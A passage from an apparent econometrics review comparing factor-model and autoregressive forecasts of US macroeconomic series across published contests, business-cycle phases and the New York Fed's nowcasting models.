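The first factor mainly tracks output and employment, and adding it to an autoregression for real activity did not improve forecasts at this horizon. Nearly all of the gain came from the second factor, which mainly tracks interest rate spreads (gaps between different interest rates), unemployment and capacity utilisation. Similarly, in Boivin and Ng's contest, factors from prices, money and interest rates improved forecasts of real series, but factors from real series did not. Both results suggest that forecasts of real activity improve most with factors that lead it.

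The first factor was enough to forecast prices, and adding more usually made the forecasts worse. This fits the Phillips curve, the idea that a strong economy pushes inflation up. In earlier work on inflation, Stock and Watson lowered the mean squared error by about another 10 percent by extracting a single factor from real-activity series only.

The target's own lags were essential for forecasting prices but nearly irrelevant for real activity. A model with factors and no lags had a ratio of 0.72 for industrial production twelve months ahead, slightly better than the general model, but its ratios were 1.14 for consumer prices and 1.55 for producer prices. The target for prices was average inflation over the coming year minus inflation in the current month. When inflation jumps for reasons specific to one index, it usually falls back, and recent changes in that index help to predict the fall.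 Factors cannot predict it because they average out movements specific to one index.

### FRED-MD and the years after 1990

McCracken and Ng extended the test to 2014 in their FRED-MD contest and split it by starting date. They added the first factor, sometimes with lags, to an autoregression. The table gives RMSFE ratios.

| Target | Months ahead | 1970–2014 | 1990–2014 | 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
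| Industrial production | 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Employment | 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Employment | 12 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Consumer prices | 12 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Core consumer prices | 1 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Core consumer prices | 12 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.91 |

The gain for industrial production is small but steady. Much of the very large gain for employment probably comes from a weak benchmark. In the 1970–2014 test, the autoregression's typical error for annualised employment growth rose from 1.5 points at the 6-month horizon to 2.1 at 12 months. In Stock and Watson's contest it rose only from about 1.6 to 1.7. McCracken and Ng chose the number of own lags together with the factor lags and then held that structure fixed. A model that already contains the factor may need few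 own lags, so dropping the factor can leave a poor autoregression. The factor model's error at 12 months was 1.7 points, about the same as that of Stock and Watson's plain autoregression over 1970–1998.

The factor improved inflation forecasts before 1990 and made them worse afterward. The averages for 1970–2014 and 1990–2014 imply a ratio of about 0.85 for core inflation twelve months ahead in 1970–1989, close to Stock and Watson's 0.84 for one factor. After 1990 the ratio was 1.34. Core inflation had become so stable that the autoregression's typical error was only about 0.6 points. The factor model's coefficients still reflected the 1970s, when inflation and activity swung widely, so it probably predicted movements in inflation that did not happen. From 2008, as activity collapsed, its typical error was 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the autoregression.

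The second factor, which in FRED-MD mainly tracks interest rate spreads, also stopped improving forecasts. Adding it to the one-factor model cut the RMSFE for industrial production twelve months ahead by 7 percent over 1970–2014 but raised it by 10 percent after 1990. Together, these figures imply a cut of about 22 percent in 1970–1989, close to the 23 percent in Stock and Watson's contest, which ended before most of the deterioration.

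### 143 series from 1985 to 2008

Eight targets are too few to establish how often factors help. In *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012), Stock and Watson forecast 143 quarterly US series one, two and four quarters ahead. They extracted factors from the 109 series that were not totals of others, and used the first five factors and four lags of the target in every forecast. They estimated each model on a rolling window of 100 quarters and scored the forecasts over 1985–2008 against an AR(4) benchmark.

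| RMSFE ratio of the five-factor model to the AR(4) | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series for which the factor model was more accurate | 85 of 143 | 59 of 143 | 53 of 143 |
| Ratio that the best 5 percent of series reached or beat | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Median ratio | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Ratio that the worst 5 percent of series reached or exceeded | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.14 |

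Factors improved forecasts for a little more than half of the series one quarter ahead and worsened them for most series at longer horizons. This is partly because estimating five extra coefficients from 100 quarters of data raises forecast error variance by about 5 percent, and RMSFE by about 2.5 percent. A median RMSFE ratio of 0.99 therefore implies that the factors would have lowered RMSFE by roughly 3 percent had their coefficients been known, but estimation error offset most of that gain.

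The test period matters even more. Stock and Watson repeated the comparison with cross-validation, leaving out a few quarters around each date, estimating the model on the rest, and forecasting the omitted date. This method uses later data to forecast earlier dates, but it needs no start-up sample, so they could score the whole period from 1960. Over 1960–2008, the factor model beat the AR(4) one quarter ahead for more than 75 percent of the series. Over 1985–2008, it did so for about half, under both cross-validation and the ordinary test. Since cross-validation gives the lower share for the later period too, the drop comes from the period and not from a change in scoring method.

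Output and inflation became much less volatile during the Great Moderation, from the mid-1980s to 2007, but they also became harder to predict. If the common factors fluctuate less while the noise in individual series does not, each series contains less shared movement to forecast.

Stock and Watson mainly wanted to test whether five factors were too few. Using 50 principal components without shrinkage gave a median error 11 percent above that of the five-factor model. Four methods that shrink the weights on less useful components toward zero did better, but one quarter ahead their median errors were still 1 to 5 percent above the five-factor model's. This suggests that, for most series, the first few factors contain the panel's useful forecasting information, so adding more usually won't improve a factor model that loses to an autoregression.

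### Forecasting the idiosyncratic component

A DFM with SV gives every idiosyncratic component its own autoregression. Smeekes and Wijler (2019), in *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, tested this part of the model on eight FRED-MD series, four real and four nominal, with data from July 1972 to October 2018. They used four factors, estimated the model on ten-year rolling windows, and forecast 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. They found that adding an autoregressive forecast of the target's idiosyncratic component improved accuracy substantially, but they do not give the size of the gain.

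Their factor model describes the levels of the series instead of growth rates, which makes the autoregression for the idiosyncratic parts more valuable. Suppose that the logarithm of a series is 3 percent above its common component, and that 98 percent of such a gap survives each month. With the autoregression, the model predicts that the series will be 2.9 percent above the common component next month and 2.4 percent above it in a year. Without it, the model predicts that the whole gap will close at once, a fall of 3 percent in a month. The idiosyncratic parts of growth rates are much less persistent. If only 20 percent of a 3-point deviation in growth survives to the next month, leaving out the autoregression changes the growth forecast by 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 percent of the level in the first example.

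For models in growth rates, the best numerical evidence on the autoregressive idiosyncratic component is Stock and Watson's comparison of factor forecasts with and without lags of the target. Adding lags greatly improved forecasts of prices but barely improved those of real activity, so the component probably matters most in a DFM with SV when the target is an inflation rate. This evidence is indirect, because the lags of a series also contain its common part.

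Smeekes and Wijler also compared the factor model with an autoregression and several other methods, using a model confidence set. This procedure drops methods until the remaining ones no longer differ significantly in accuracy, so that the set contains the best method with a chosen probability, here 90 percent. The autoregression stayed in the set for all eight series one month ahead but dropped out for four of them twelve months ahead. For employment at the longer horizon, only a factor-augmented vector autoregression remained, which is a small VAR of the target series with four estimated factors added. For the other three real series, methods that used the whole panel generally did better than small systems.

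How the target was transformed mattered as much as the choice of method. At twelve months, forecasts of price series were substantially more accurate when the forecaster differenced the log price once, treating inflation as stationary, instead of twice as the official codes prescribe. Errors in classifying the other series in the panel had little effect because the factors averaged them out. McCracken and Ng found a similar advantage for prices in their quarterly panel. Smeekes and Wijler's benchmark autoregression follows the official codes, which puts it at a disadvantage for prices, so beating it at twelve months is weaker evidence for a rival method than it seems.

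### Results by type of series

The next table compares the contests. The first two columns of ratios are for forecasts twelve months ahead, and the last gives the median ratio within each group of series for forecasts one quarter ahead.

| Type of series | Stock and Watson's 2002 paper, 1970–1998 | McCracken and Ng, 1990–2014 | Stock and Watson's 2012 paper, 1985–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
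| GDP and its components | – | – | 0.97 |
| Employment | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Unemployment rates | – | – | 0.88 |
| Inventories and orders | – | – | 0.98 |
| Housing starts | – | – | 1.03 |
| Consumer prices | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.00 (all prices) |
| Wages | – | – | 1.00 |
| Interest rates | – | – | 0.99 |
| Money and credit | – | – | 0.99 |
| Exchange rates | – | – | 1.01 |
| Stock prices | – | – | 1.00 |

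Real activity is the only area in which factors improve forecasts in every contest. From 1985 on, they typically improve output forecasts by 3 to 5 percent. Among the 143 series, the largest improvement is for unemployment, where the forecast error is 12 percent smaller.

Factors improved inflation forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s but made them worse after 1990. In the quarterly contest, they did not improve forecasts of the typical price series. The results also depend on whether the forecaster assumes that inflation returns to an average, and this assumption sometimes matters more than the factors.

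For interest rates, exchange rates and stock prices, the median gain is at most 1 percent. Stock and Watson found that none of their methods helped much with exchange rates or stock prices. Traders have a strong incentive to act on any predictable movement in a price, and doing so removes the predictability.

Housing is different because the first five factors seem to miss useful information. For housing series, the AR(4) was 3 percent more accurate than the five-factor model, and a method that averages over many models and can use 50 components was nearly 4 percent more accurate. These results fit a weak housing factor that does not rank among the first five. Inventories and orders follow the same pattern, with the averaging method 8 percent more accurate than the five-factor model. A benchmark DFM with two to five factors may therefore be easy to beat on these two groups.

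### Results by horizon

The contests differ on how gains change with the forecast horizon. Stock and Watson's 2002 gains for industrial production rose from 17 percent at six months to 25 percent at twelve and stayed there at 24 months. In their 2012 contest, fewer series showed gains at longer horizons. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, which forecasts the growth of real output and investment, also found gains at short horizons, but the diffusion indices did not extend how far ahead the forecasts had any value.

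Interest rate spreads lost much of their predictive power, which can explain most of this disagreement. Large gains in forecasts one or two years ahead require a factor that moves well before the target variable. Spreads moved well before output in the 1970s and 1980s. Once they stopped doing so, only the short-horizon gains from momentum shared across series remained.

Smeekes and Wijler's methods differ more at twelve months than at one, which looks like an exception. But their model confidence set tests whether differences are statistically detectable, and their test period runs from the 1980s to 2018, with different models, windows and price transformations. Their employment result agrees with McCracken and Ng's large twelve-month gain, so factors may still help forecast employment at long horizons, even if a weak benchmark exaggerates the gain.

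### What these designs can hide

**Revised data.** All of these contests use data as revised years later. Stock and Watson's 2002 paper, for example, forecasts 1970 with the May 1999 figures and ignores publication delays. It is unclear whether this favors the factor model or the autoregression. A forecaster in 1970 would have had noisier data for the factors, but also an unrevised latest value for the autoregression, and averaging many series might have helped more with noisy data. Only tests on data vintages, the figures available at each forecast date, can settle this. The 2026 contest MACROCAST uses them.

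Some designs use later information in other ways. McCracken and Ng chose lag lengths using data through 2003, although their forecasts start in 1970, and they describe the factors as estimated on data through 2014. If they computed the weights once from the whole sample, the 1970 factor reflects the correlations of later decades. This could only favour the factor model, so its failure on inflation after 1990 is more convincing.

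Stock and Watson's 2002 paper reports 16 versions of the factor forecast for each target at twelve months, or 128 ratios in all. Picking the best version for industrial production after seeing the results gives a ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the general model, whose size was chosen again at each date. The finding that two factors are enough for real activity also came from the results, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known it. McCracken and Ng's later test is a fair test of that finding, and the second factor failed it after 1990.

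McCracken and Ng mark 20 of their 36 comparisons with the autoregression as statistically significant gains. The three test periods are nested and all end in 2014, so good forecasts from 2008 onward count three times. They also test only for improvements, so they mark an RMSFE gain of about half a percent for consumer prices one month ahead but not the near doubling of the error for core inflation after 2008.

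Counting wins across many series has a similar weakness. If 143 comparisons were independent coin tosses, 85 wins would be a little more than two standard deviations above half. But the comparisons are far from independent, since 37 of the series are prices and many others are parts of the same total. However, a model with useless factors should win fewer than half of the contests, because estimating the factors adds error to its forecasts.

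An autoregressive benchmark with too few lags overstates the gain from using factors, and the BIC tends to choose few lags. In Stock and Watson's 2002 contest it often chose a single lag for the vector autoregressions, and those forecasts were somewhat worse than ones with four lags throughout. Stock and Watson used the BIC for their univariate benchmark too. They also forecast directly at each horizon, while Marcellino and colleagues found that iterated autoregressions are usually a little more accurate for real series. These choices alone can't explain the 25 percent gain for industrial production, but they could explain gains of 3 to 5 percent, since extra lags removed about that much in the two-speed example.

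A single error ratio for 1970–2014 can combine a large early gain with a later loss. For core inflation twelve months ahead, the ratio of the model's errors to the autoregression's is 0.90 over the whole period, a modest improvement, but it is about 0.85 before 1990 and 1.34 afterwards. The early errors are much larger, so they dominate the average. Large errors during recessions can also dominate an average, although recessions are much shorter.

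Publication bias makes the average published gain larger than the gain a forecaster should expect, because researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to print, contests that the new method wins. None of these contests can measure the bias, because the unpublished results are missing. Researchers usually look for it with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and can also show which designs produce larger gains. Stock and Watson cite a meta-analysis of factor forecasts by Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler (2008), and give its finding of mixed performance as a reason for testing whether other methods could do better. Their own contest is evidence that unfavourable results do get published, because they did the most to popularise factor forecasts and their model lost to an AR(4) for 90 of 143 series a year ahead.

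## Forecast contests split into recessions and expansions

Recessions make up about a tenth of the quarters since 1985, but forecast errors in those quarters are so large that they can determine which model has the lower RMSFE. Some economists therefore score recessions and expansions separately. Factor models and autoregressions look about equally accurate over the whole period, but the separate scores show that factor models were usually better in recessions and slightly worse in expansions.

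### 216 series from 1985 to 2018

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, repeated Stock and Watson's 2012 contest on newer data and then split the results into recessions and expansions. They forecast 216 FRED-QD series one, two and four quarters ahead, from the start of 1985 to mid-2018. The factor model again had five factors and four lags of the target, and the benchmark was an AR(4). They re-estimated both models every quarter on all the data since 1960, using revised figures.

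Over the whole period, the median RMSFE ratio was 1.000 one quarter ahead and 1.006 two and four quarters ahead, and the factor model was more accurate for about half of the series. In expansions, it was more accurate for 39, 25 and 25 percent of series one, two and four quarters ahead, compared with 62, 63 and 69 percent in recessions. The median ratio four quarters ahead was 1.07 in expansions and 0.91 in recessions. For the best 5 percent of series one quarter ahead, the factor model cut the error by at least 41 percent in recessions and at least 7.5 percent in expansions.

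For about 45 percent of the series, the factor model was more accurate than the autoregression only in recessions. It was more accurate in both recessions and expansions for about 20 percent, and less accurate in both for about 30 percent. The table gives RMSFE ratios for six well-known series.

| Target | 1 quarter, all | 1 quarter, expansions | 1 quarter, recessions | 4 quarters, all | 4 quarters, expansions | 4 quarters, recessions |
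|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Consumption | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Private investment | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Hours worked | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Consumer prices | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

Consumer prices are the exception, since the factor model's forecasts were worst in recessions. For about half of all price series, the factor model and the autoregression were equally accurate in most quarters, but the factor model's errors were much larger in a few. Results were best for output, industrial production, employment, inventories and orders, and firms' balance sheets, and moderate to poor for housing, prices and stock prices. The autoregression tended to forecast exchange rates better in both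 recessions and expansions.

### How a full-period average hides the split

The ratio for the whole period is a weighted average of the ratios for the two phases, after squaring:

$$r^2 = w\,r_{\text{rec}}^2 + (1-w)\,r_{\text{exp}}^2.$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the autoregression's total squared error that comes from recession quarters. For GDP one quarter ahead, the ratios in the table imply a weight of 0.42, although only about 14 of the 134 quarters were in recession. Four quarters ahead, the weight is 0.73, so the factor model's ratio of 0.91 mostly reflects the recessions. In the other four-fifths of the period, its error was 23 percent larger than the autoregression's.

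Siliverstovs and Wochner conclude that, for at least two-thirds of the series, the full-period ratio overstates the factor model's accuracy in expansions and understates it in recessions. The full-period ratio is still the right measure for a forecaster who cares equally about every unit of squared error, but it is a misleading guide to the next quarter, which will most likely be an expansion.

They also compared the models quarter by quarter, subtracting the factor model's squared error from the autoregression's and keeping a running total of the differences. In the invented four-quarter example that introduced the RMSFE, the differences are −0.75, 0, 5 and 0, so the running total is −0.75, −0.75, 4.25 and 4.25. A jump like this one means that the factor model's advantage came from a few quarters, while a steady climb would mean that it was slightly better throughout. For most series, the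 totals moved in jumps, usually during recessions. In expansions, the median difference across the 216 series was close to zero in almost every quarter.

### Recession windows, significance and robustness

The recession dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), but Siliverstovs and Wochner extend each recession by one quarter for two-quarter forecasts and by three quarters for four-quarter forecasts. Growth measured over several quarters can include part of a recession that has already ended. For example, growth over the year to early 2010 includes the last quarter of the recession that ended in mid-2009. The extension raises the number of recession quarters from about 14 to about 17 for two-quarter forecasts and about 23 for four-quarter forecasts.

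They tested each series with a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test, using critical values that allow for nested models. In recessions, the factor model was significantly better at the 5 percent level for 38, 44 and 48 percent of series at the three horizons, compared with 29, 21 and 20 percent in expansions. Even in recessions, the gain was significant for fewer than half of the series, which is unsurprising with so few recession quarters.

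These critical values are lenient because the test is only for whether the factors have any predictive value, which a model can show even when estimation error cancels its gain. For consumer prices in expansions, a ratio of 1.0004 counted as significant at the 10 percent level. One alternative benchmark averaged the forecasts of many small regressions, each with the target's lags and one other series. The models were not nested in this comparison, so Siliverstovs and Wochner used ordinary critical values. One quarter ahead, the share of significant gains fell to 22 percent in recessions and to 4 percent in expansions, the latter about the share expected by chance.

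The next table gives the percentage of series for which the factor model was more accurate when one part of the design was changed at a time.

| Design | 1 quarter, expansions | 1 quarter, recessions | 4 quarters, expansions | 4 quarters, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | 39 | 62 | 25 | 69 |
| Recession windows not extended | 39 | 62 | 31 | 79 |
| Estimation on a rolling window | 45 | 56 | 34 | 53 |
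| Benchmark: historical mean | 73 | 74 | 52 | 75 |
| Benchmark: AR(1) | 47 | 63 | 31 | 72 |
| Benchmark: average of small regressions | 33 | 59 | 22 | 66 |
| One factor | 41 | 57 | 26 | 54 |
| Ten factors | 36 | 58 | 19 | 63 |
| Forecasts start in 1980 | 46 | 71 | 26 | 71 |

The factor model does better in recessions in every row, but the size of the difference depends on the design. The rolling window, which drops old data as it moves forward, weakens the result most. With it, the median ratio in recessions four quarters ahead is 0.99, compared with 0.91 in the main design, and the share of significant gains is higher in expansions than in recessions at all three horizons. Siliverstovs and Wochner describe the asymmetry under rolling estimation as slightly less pronounced, which understates the change. The result may weaken because a rolling window eventually drops the deep recessions of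 the 1970s and early 1980s, which contain much of the information about how series behave in a slump.

### The same split for GDP growth

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, had already found this pattern for GDP growth, using only data that forecasters had at the time. They compared an AR(2)'s forecasts from 1992 to 2010 with those of nonlinear autoregressions, vector autoregressions, a structural model of the whole economy, the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters and a dynamic factor model with Markov switching. In this last model, the factor's average growth switches between a high and a low value, and the model estimates the probability that the economy is in the low state.

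Chauvet and Potter found that forecasting was harder in recessions for the models they studied. In expansions, none was clearly more accurate than the AR(2). In recessions, only the Markov-switching factor model and the Blue Chip survey were significantly more accurate than the AR(2), while the vector autoregressions were less accurate. Using more series is therefore not enough, and they suggest separate models for normal times and for abrupt downturns.

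Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, applied the same split to a regression with twelve monthly indicators and stochastic volatility. The forecasts cover 107 quarters, 14 of them in recession. In expansions, the model was about as accurate as the historical average of GDP growth. Over the whole period, its RMSFE was up to 22 percent lower than that of an AR(2), but most of the gain came from a few recession quarters, when the reduction reached almost 60 percent. The average forecast from separate one-indicator models severely underestimated the depth of the 2007–2009 recession, while the model with all twelve indicators avoided this error once enough monthly data had arrived.

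The result also holds for a factor model in regular use. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, found that the bank's nowcasts for 2002 to mid-2020 were at best about as accurate as the historical average in expansions. In recessions, including the first two quarters of the pandemic, their mean squared error was about 90 percent lower than that of the historical average, an RMSFE ratio of about 0.32. However, Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, found modest gains in expansions and larger ones in recessions when they forecast GDP from components of the national accounts.

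### The Great Moderation

The calm decades from the mid-1980s had few recessions, and those before 2007 were mild. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, measured how much of larger models' advantage remained in this period. They forecast nine US series from a panel of 131, estimating each model on the latest ten years of monthly data. They report squared errors relative to a naive forecast that predicts a constant change. The table converts these into RMSFE ratios for twelve-month-ahead forecasts and also compares the factor model directly with the autoregression.

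| Target | Factor model vs autoregression, 1971–1984 | Factor model vs autoregression, 1985–2002 | Factor model vs naive, 1971–1984 | Factor model vs naive, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| Employment | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Consumer prices | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

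For industrial production, the factor model's typical error fell from 4.3 to 3.7 percentage points of growth, but the naive forecast's error fell more, from 6.6 to 3.4. Professional forecasters also lost most or all of their advantage. Four quarters ahead, the Federal Reserve staff's RMSFE for inflation was about half that of a naive forecast in 1975–1984 and 9 percent larger in 1985–1999. For output, the ratio of the staff's RMSFE to the naive forecast's rose from 0.65 to 0.94.

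D'Agostino and colleagues then tested whether smaller shocks had caused the decline. They fitted a small vector autoregression to three factors and a target in each period, and simulated economies that combined the coefficients from one period with the shock variances from the other. For consumer prices, the error relative to the naive forecast was 0.42 when both coefficients and shock variances came from the early period, and 1.03 when both came from the later one. Early coefficients with late shocks gave 0.49, and late coefficients with early shocks gave 0.90. The change in coefficients explains most of the decline for this series. In an earlier version of the paper, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) traced much of the decline for real activity to a weaker link between output and the slope of the yield curve, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

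This is evidence that a shortage of recessions does not explain the whole decline. But the later period ends in 2002, so it excludes the deep recession in which Siliverstovs and Wochner's factor model made large gains. The simulations also hold shock variances constant within each period, so they cannot separate recessions from expansions.

### How larger common shocks can produce the split

Factors can help more in recessions even if no coefficient ever changes. In the two-speed example, where both parts of the target have variance 1, the AR(1) uses the average of the persistences $\phi$ and $\delta$, so its forecast differs from the best one by

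$$\frac{\phi-\delta}{2}\,(f_t - v_t).$$

The expected square of this gap is $\tfrac{1}{4}(\phi-\delta)^2(f_t^2+1)$, which grows with the square of the factor's distance from its average. When the factor is three standard deviations below average, the AR(1)'s avoidable squared error is ten times as large as when the factor is at its average.

Suppose the persistences are 0.9 and 0.6, and that estimating five extra coefficients on 150 quarters raises the factor model's error variance by about 3 percent. With the factor at its average, the error variances are 0.858 for the factor model and 0.853 for the AR(1), so the RMSFE ratio is 1.003. With the factor at −3, the AR(1)'s error variance rises to 1.055 and the ratio falls to 0.90. The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because errors in the factor's coefficient matter more when the factor is extreme, and the 3 percent rule of thumb then understates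 the effect of estimation error.

In an expansion the factor stays near its average, and the error from estimating extra coefficients can outweigh the little information the factor adds. In a recession a large common shock pushes the factor far from its average, and most series then return toward their own averages at the factor's speed instead of their own. The forecasting gain may also start earlier than in this example, because some series, such as orders, fall before output does, while an autoregression can respond only after the target has fallen.

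This explanation fits the results for one factor and for five. With one factor, the median ratio four quarters ahead was 1.02 in expansions and 0.99 in recessions. With five factors it was 1.07 and 0.91, so the larger model did worse in expansions and better in recessions. The explanation does not fit the result for consumer prices, for which the factor model's errors in recessions were larger than the autoregression's.

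### How far forecasters can rely on the split

The evidence comes from only three recessions between 1985 and mid-2018, and the one that began in 2007 accounts for half of the recession quarters. Having 216 series does not make up for this, because they all cover the same recessions. The pattern holds when the forecasts start in 1980, which adds two recessions, but five is still a small sample.

Evaluating forecasts only on quarters that turned out to be recessions also favours pessimistic forecasts. Suppose growth is 3 percent in expansions and −2 percent in recessions, and an autoregression always forecasts 2.5. A rival that always forecasts 1 has a recession error of 3 points against 4.5, a ratio of 0.67, even though it contains no information about when recessions come. Its error in expansions is four times the autoregression's. The GDP results one quarter ahead, with ratios of 0.77 in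 recessions, 1.17 in expansions and 1.02 overall, could come from a forecast with no more useful information than the autoregression. This cannot explain the results for investment and unemployment, where the factor model was more accurate in both phases. A good result in recessions is therefore convincing only when the full-period ratio is also below 1 or the expansion losses are small.

Forecasters also don't know the phase when they have to choose a model. The NBER announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. But a forecaster may need only a rough probability. Set the autoregression's mean squared error for GDP one quarter ahead to 1 in expansions. The ratios and weight above then imply 6.2 for the autoregression in recessions, and 1.36 and 3.7 for the factor model in the two phases. The factor model has the lower expected error whenever the probability of recession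 $p$ satisfies

$$p\,(6.2-3.7) > (1-p)\,(1.36-1),$$

which means above about 12 percent. Recessions made up about 10 percent of the quarters, so a modest warning sign would be enough to justify switching.

Switching with perfect knowledge of the phase would give an RMSFE ratio of 0.91 one quarter ahead, compared with 1.02 for always using the factor model. Four quarters ahead, the ratios are 0.83 and 0.91. These gains from switching are upper limits, because the calculation uses the same few recessions to set the rule and to score it, and real warning signs are sometimes wrong.

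A forecaster can also combine the two forecasts, weighting each by its recent accuracy. Suppose the weights are inversely proportional to a running average of squared errors in which the newest quarter counts for 20 percent. With the same GDP figures, the factor model's weight would be 0.42 after a long expansion, 0.53 after one recession quarter and 0.60 after four. The weights shift only after the first large error, and publication delays add to the lag, so the combination misses part of the gain. A Markov-switching factor model can adjust sooner because it updates its recession probability from the monthly series.

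*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) gives guidance on evaluating and improving forecasts when economic relationships change. For recessions, *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence* proposes tests that let the difference in accuracy depend on an economic variable, with a threshold determined by the data. A forecaster could choose a variable that is already observable, such as the latest change in unemployment, to avoid waiting for official recession dates. This choice also removes the advantage that the outcome-based split gives to a model that always predicts weak growth, because the groups no longer depend on the growth rate being forecast.

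## Real-time tests and nowcasting systems in use

Official GDP figures arrive late for forecasters trying to detect a recession while it is happening. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends and revises it twice over the next two months. Employment, factory output and business survey data come out sooner, and a nowcast uses them to estimate GDP growth before the official figure is published. An autoregression for GDP cannot use these data because its only input is past GDP.

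### From monthly releases to quarterly GDP

Most indicators are monthly and GDP is quarterly, so nowcasters usually write the factor model in months and treat monthly GDP growth as an unobserved series. The quarterly figure supplies one observation every third month, and the Kalman filter handles the other two months as missing data. A quarter's output is roughly the average of its three monthly levels, so first-quarter growth depends on five monthly growth rates:

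$$g_{Q1} \approx \tfrac{1}{3}g_{Nov} + \tfrac{2}{3}g_{Dec} + g_{Jan} + \tfrac{2}{3}g_{Feb} + \tfrac{1}{3}g_{Mar}.$$

January counts most because a fall in January lowers the level of output in all three months of the quarter, while a fall in March lowers it in only one. If output grows by 0.2 percent every month, quarterly growth is 0.6 percent. A fall of 1 percent in March would cut that to 0.2 percent, and the same fall in January would cut it to −0.6 percent.

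The nowcast changes when a release differs from the model's forecast of it. Forecasters call this difference the news, and the model multiplies it by a weight to update the nowcast. In an invented example with one factor, the nowcast for first-quarter growth is 2.0 percent at an annual rate when the January industrial production figure comes out in mid-February.

1. The model had forecast growth of 0.1 percent, and the published figure is −0.4, so the news is −0.5.
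2. Industrial production has a loading of 0.5 and an idiosyncratic variance of 0.25, and the model's estimate of January's factor has a variance of 0.25. The weight on the factor is 0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5² × 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4, so the estimate of January's factor falls by 0.2.
3. The factor has a persistence of 0.8, so the forecasts for February and March fall by 0.16 and 0.13.
4. Monthly GDP growth has a loading of 0.2. If earlier data have already settled the November and December factors, quarterly growth falls by 0.2 × (0.2 + ⅔ × 0.16 + ⅓ × 0.13) = 0.07 percent, or 0.28 at an annual rate.

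The nowcast drops from 2.0 to about 1.7. The weight on the surprise depends on how uncertain the factor estimate is before the release. If employment and survey data had already cut the variance of January's factor from 0.25 to 0.05, the weight would be 0.10 instead of 0.4, and the same surprise would lower the nowcast by only 0.07 points. Early releases therefore tend to move a nowcast more than late ones of equal quality.

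### How the pandemic broke the first New York Fed model

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and updated it weekly. The model was a DFM with constant shock variances, estimated on the most recent 15 years of data. The bank suspended publication in September 2021 because, as Almuzara and colleagues explain, extreme swings in many input series during the pandemic had made the model hard to estimate.

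Constant variances cause two problems in such a period. First, the model gives a surprise the same weight whatever its size. In the example, a surprise of −5 instead of −0.5 would lower the nowcast by 2.8 points instead of 0.28, even though so large a surprise is probably a one-off. Second, one extreme month can dominate the estimates when the forecaster re-estimates the model. Suppose a series has 180 ordinary months with a variance of 1, followed by one month that is 20 standard deviations from the mean. That month supplies 400 of the 580 units of squared variation, or 69 percent. If several series collapse in the same month, their estimated loadings mostly describe that month. A 15-year window would keep the month in the data until 2035.

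New claims for unemployment insurance rose in April 2020 by 332 times the standard deviation of the previous 35 years, according to Antolin-Diaz and colleagues. They found that a constant-variance model could handle the 2020 data only if they censored outliers by hand. A version with only stochastic volatility added was also extremely unstable. Random-walk volatility falls only slowly after such a jump.

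Their full model adds a Student-t outlier term, so larger surprises get less weight. In the invented example, with plausible values for that term (four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.22), a surprise of −0.5 lowers the January factor by 0.16, and one of −5 lowers it by only 0.12.

### The 2023 relaunch

The New York Fed relaunched its nowcast in September 2023 with a model called Staff Nowcast 2.0, which has 35 monthly and quarterly series and five factors. All the series load on a global factor. Survey, labour-market and price series each also load on a factor of their own, and a fifth factor is active only from March to September 2020, for series that the pandemic disrupted. The factors follow a vector autoregression with four lags. Unlike the first model, it allows each factor to affect the others. Both factor and idiosyncratic shocks have stochastic volatility and occasional outliers.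 The bank now estimates the model on all data since 1985. It can use older data from a more volatile economy because the model lets volatility and long-run growth drift. The bank re-estimates the parameters once a quarter and updates the nowcast every Friday.

Almuzara and colleagues evaluated the model by reconstructing the nowcasts it would have produced each week since 2006, using the data vintages available at the time. The table gives RMSFEs against the first official GDP estimate, in percentage points of annualised growth, calculated as the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

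| Time before the GDP release | First model, 2006–2019 | 2.0 model, 2006–2019 | 2.0 model, late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.83 |
| One month | 1.18 | 1.22 | 2.55 |
| One day | 1.22 | 1.14 | 2.77 |

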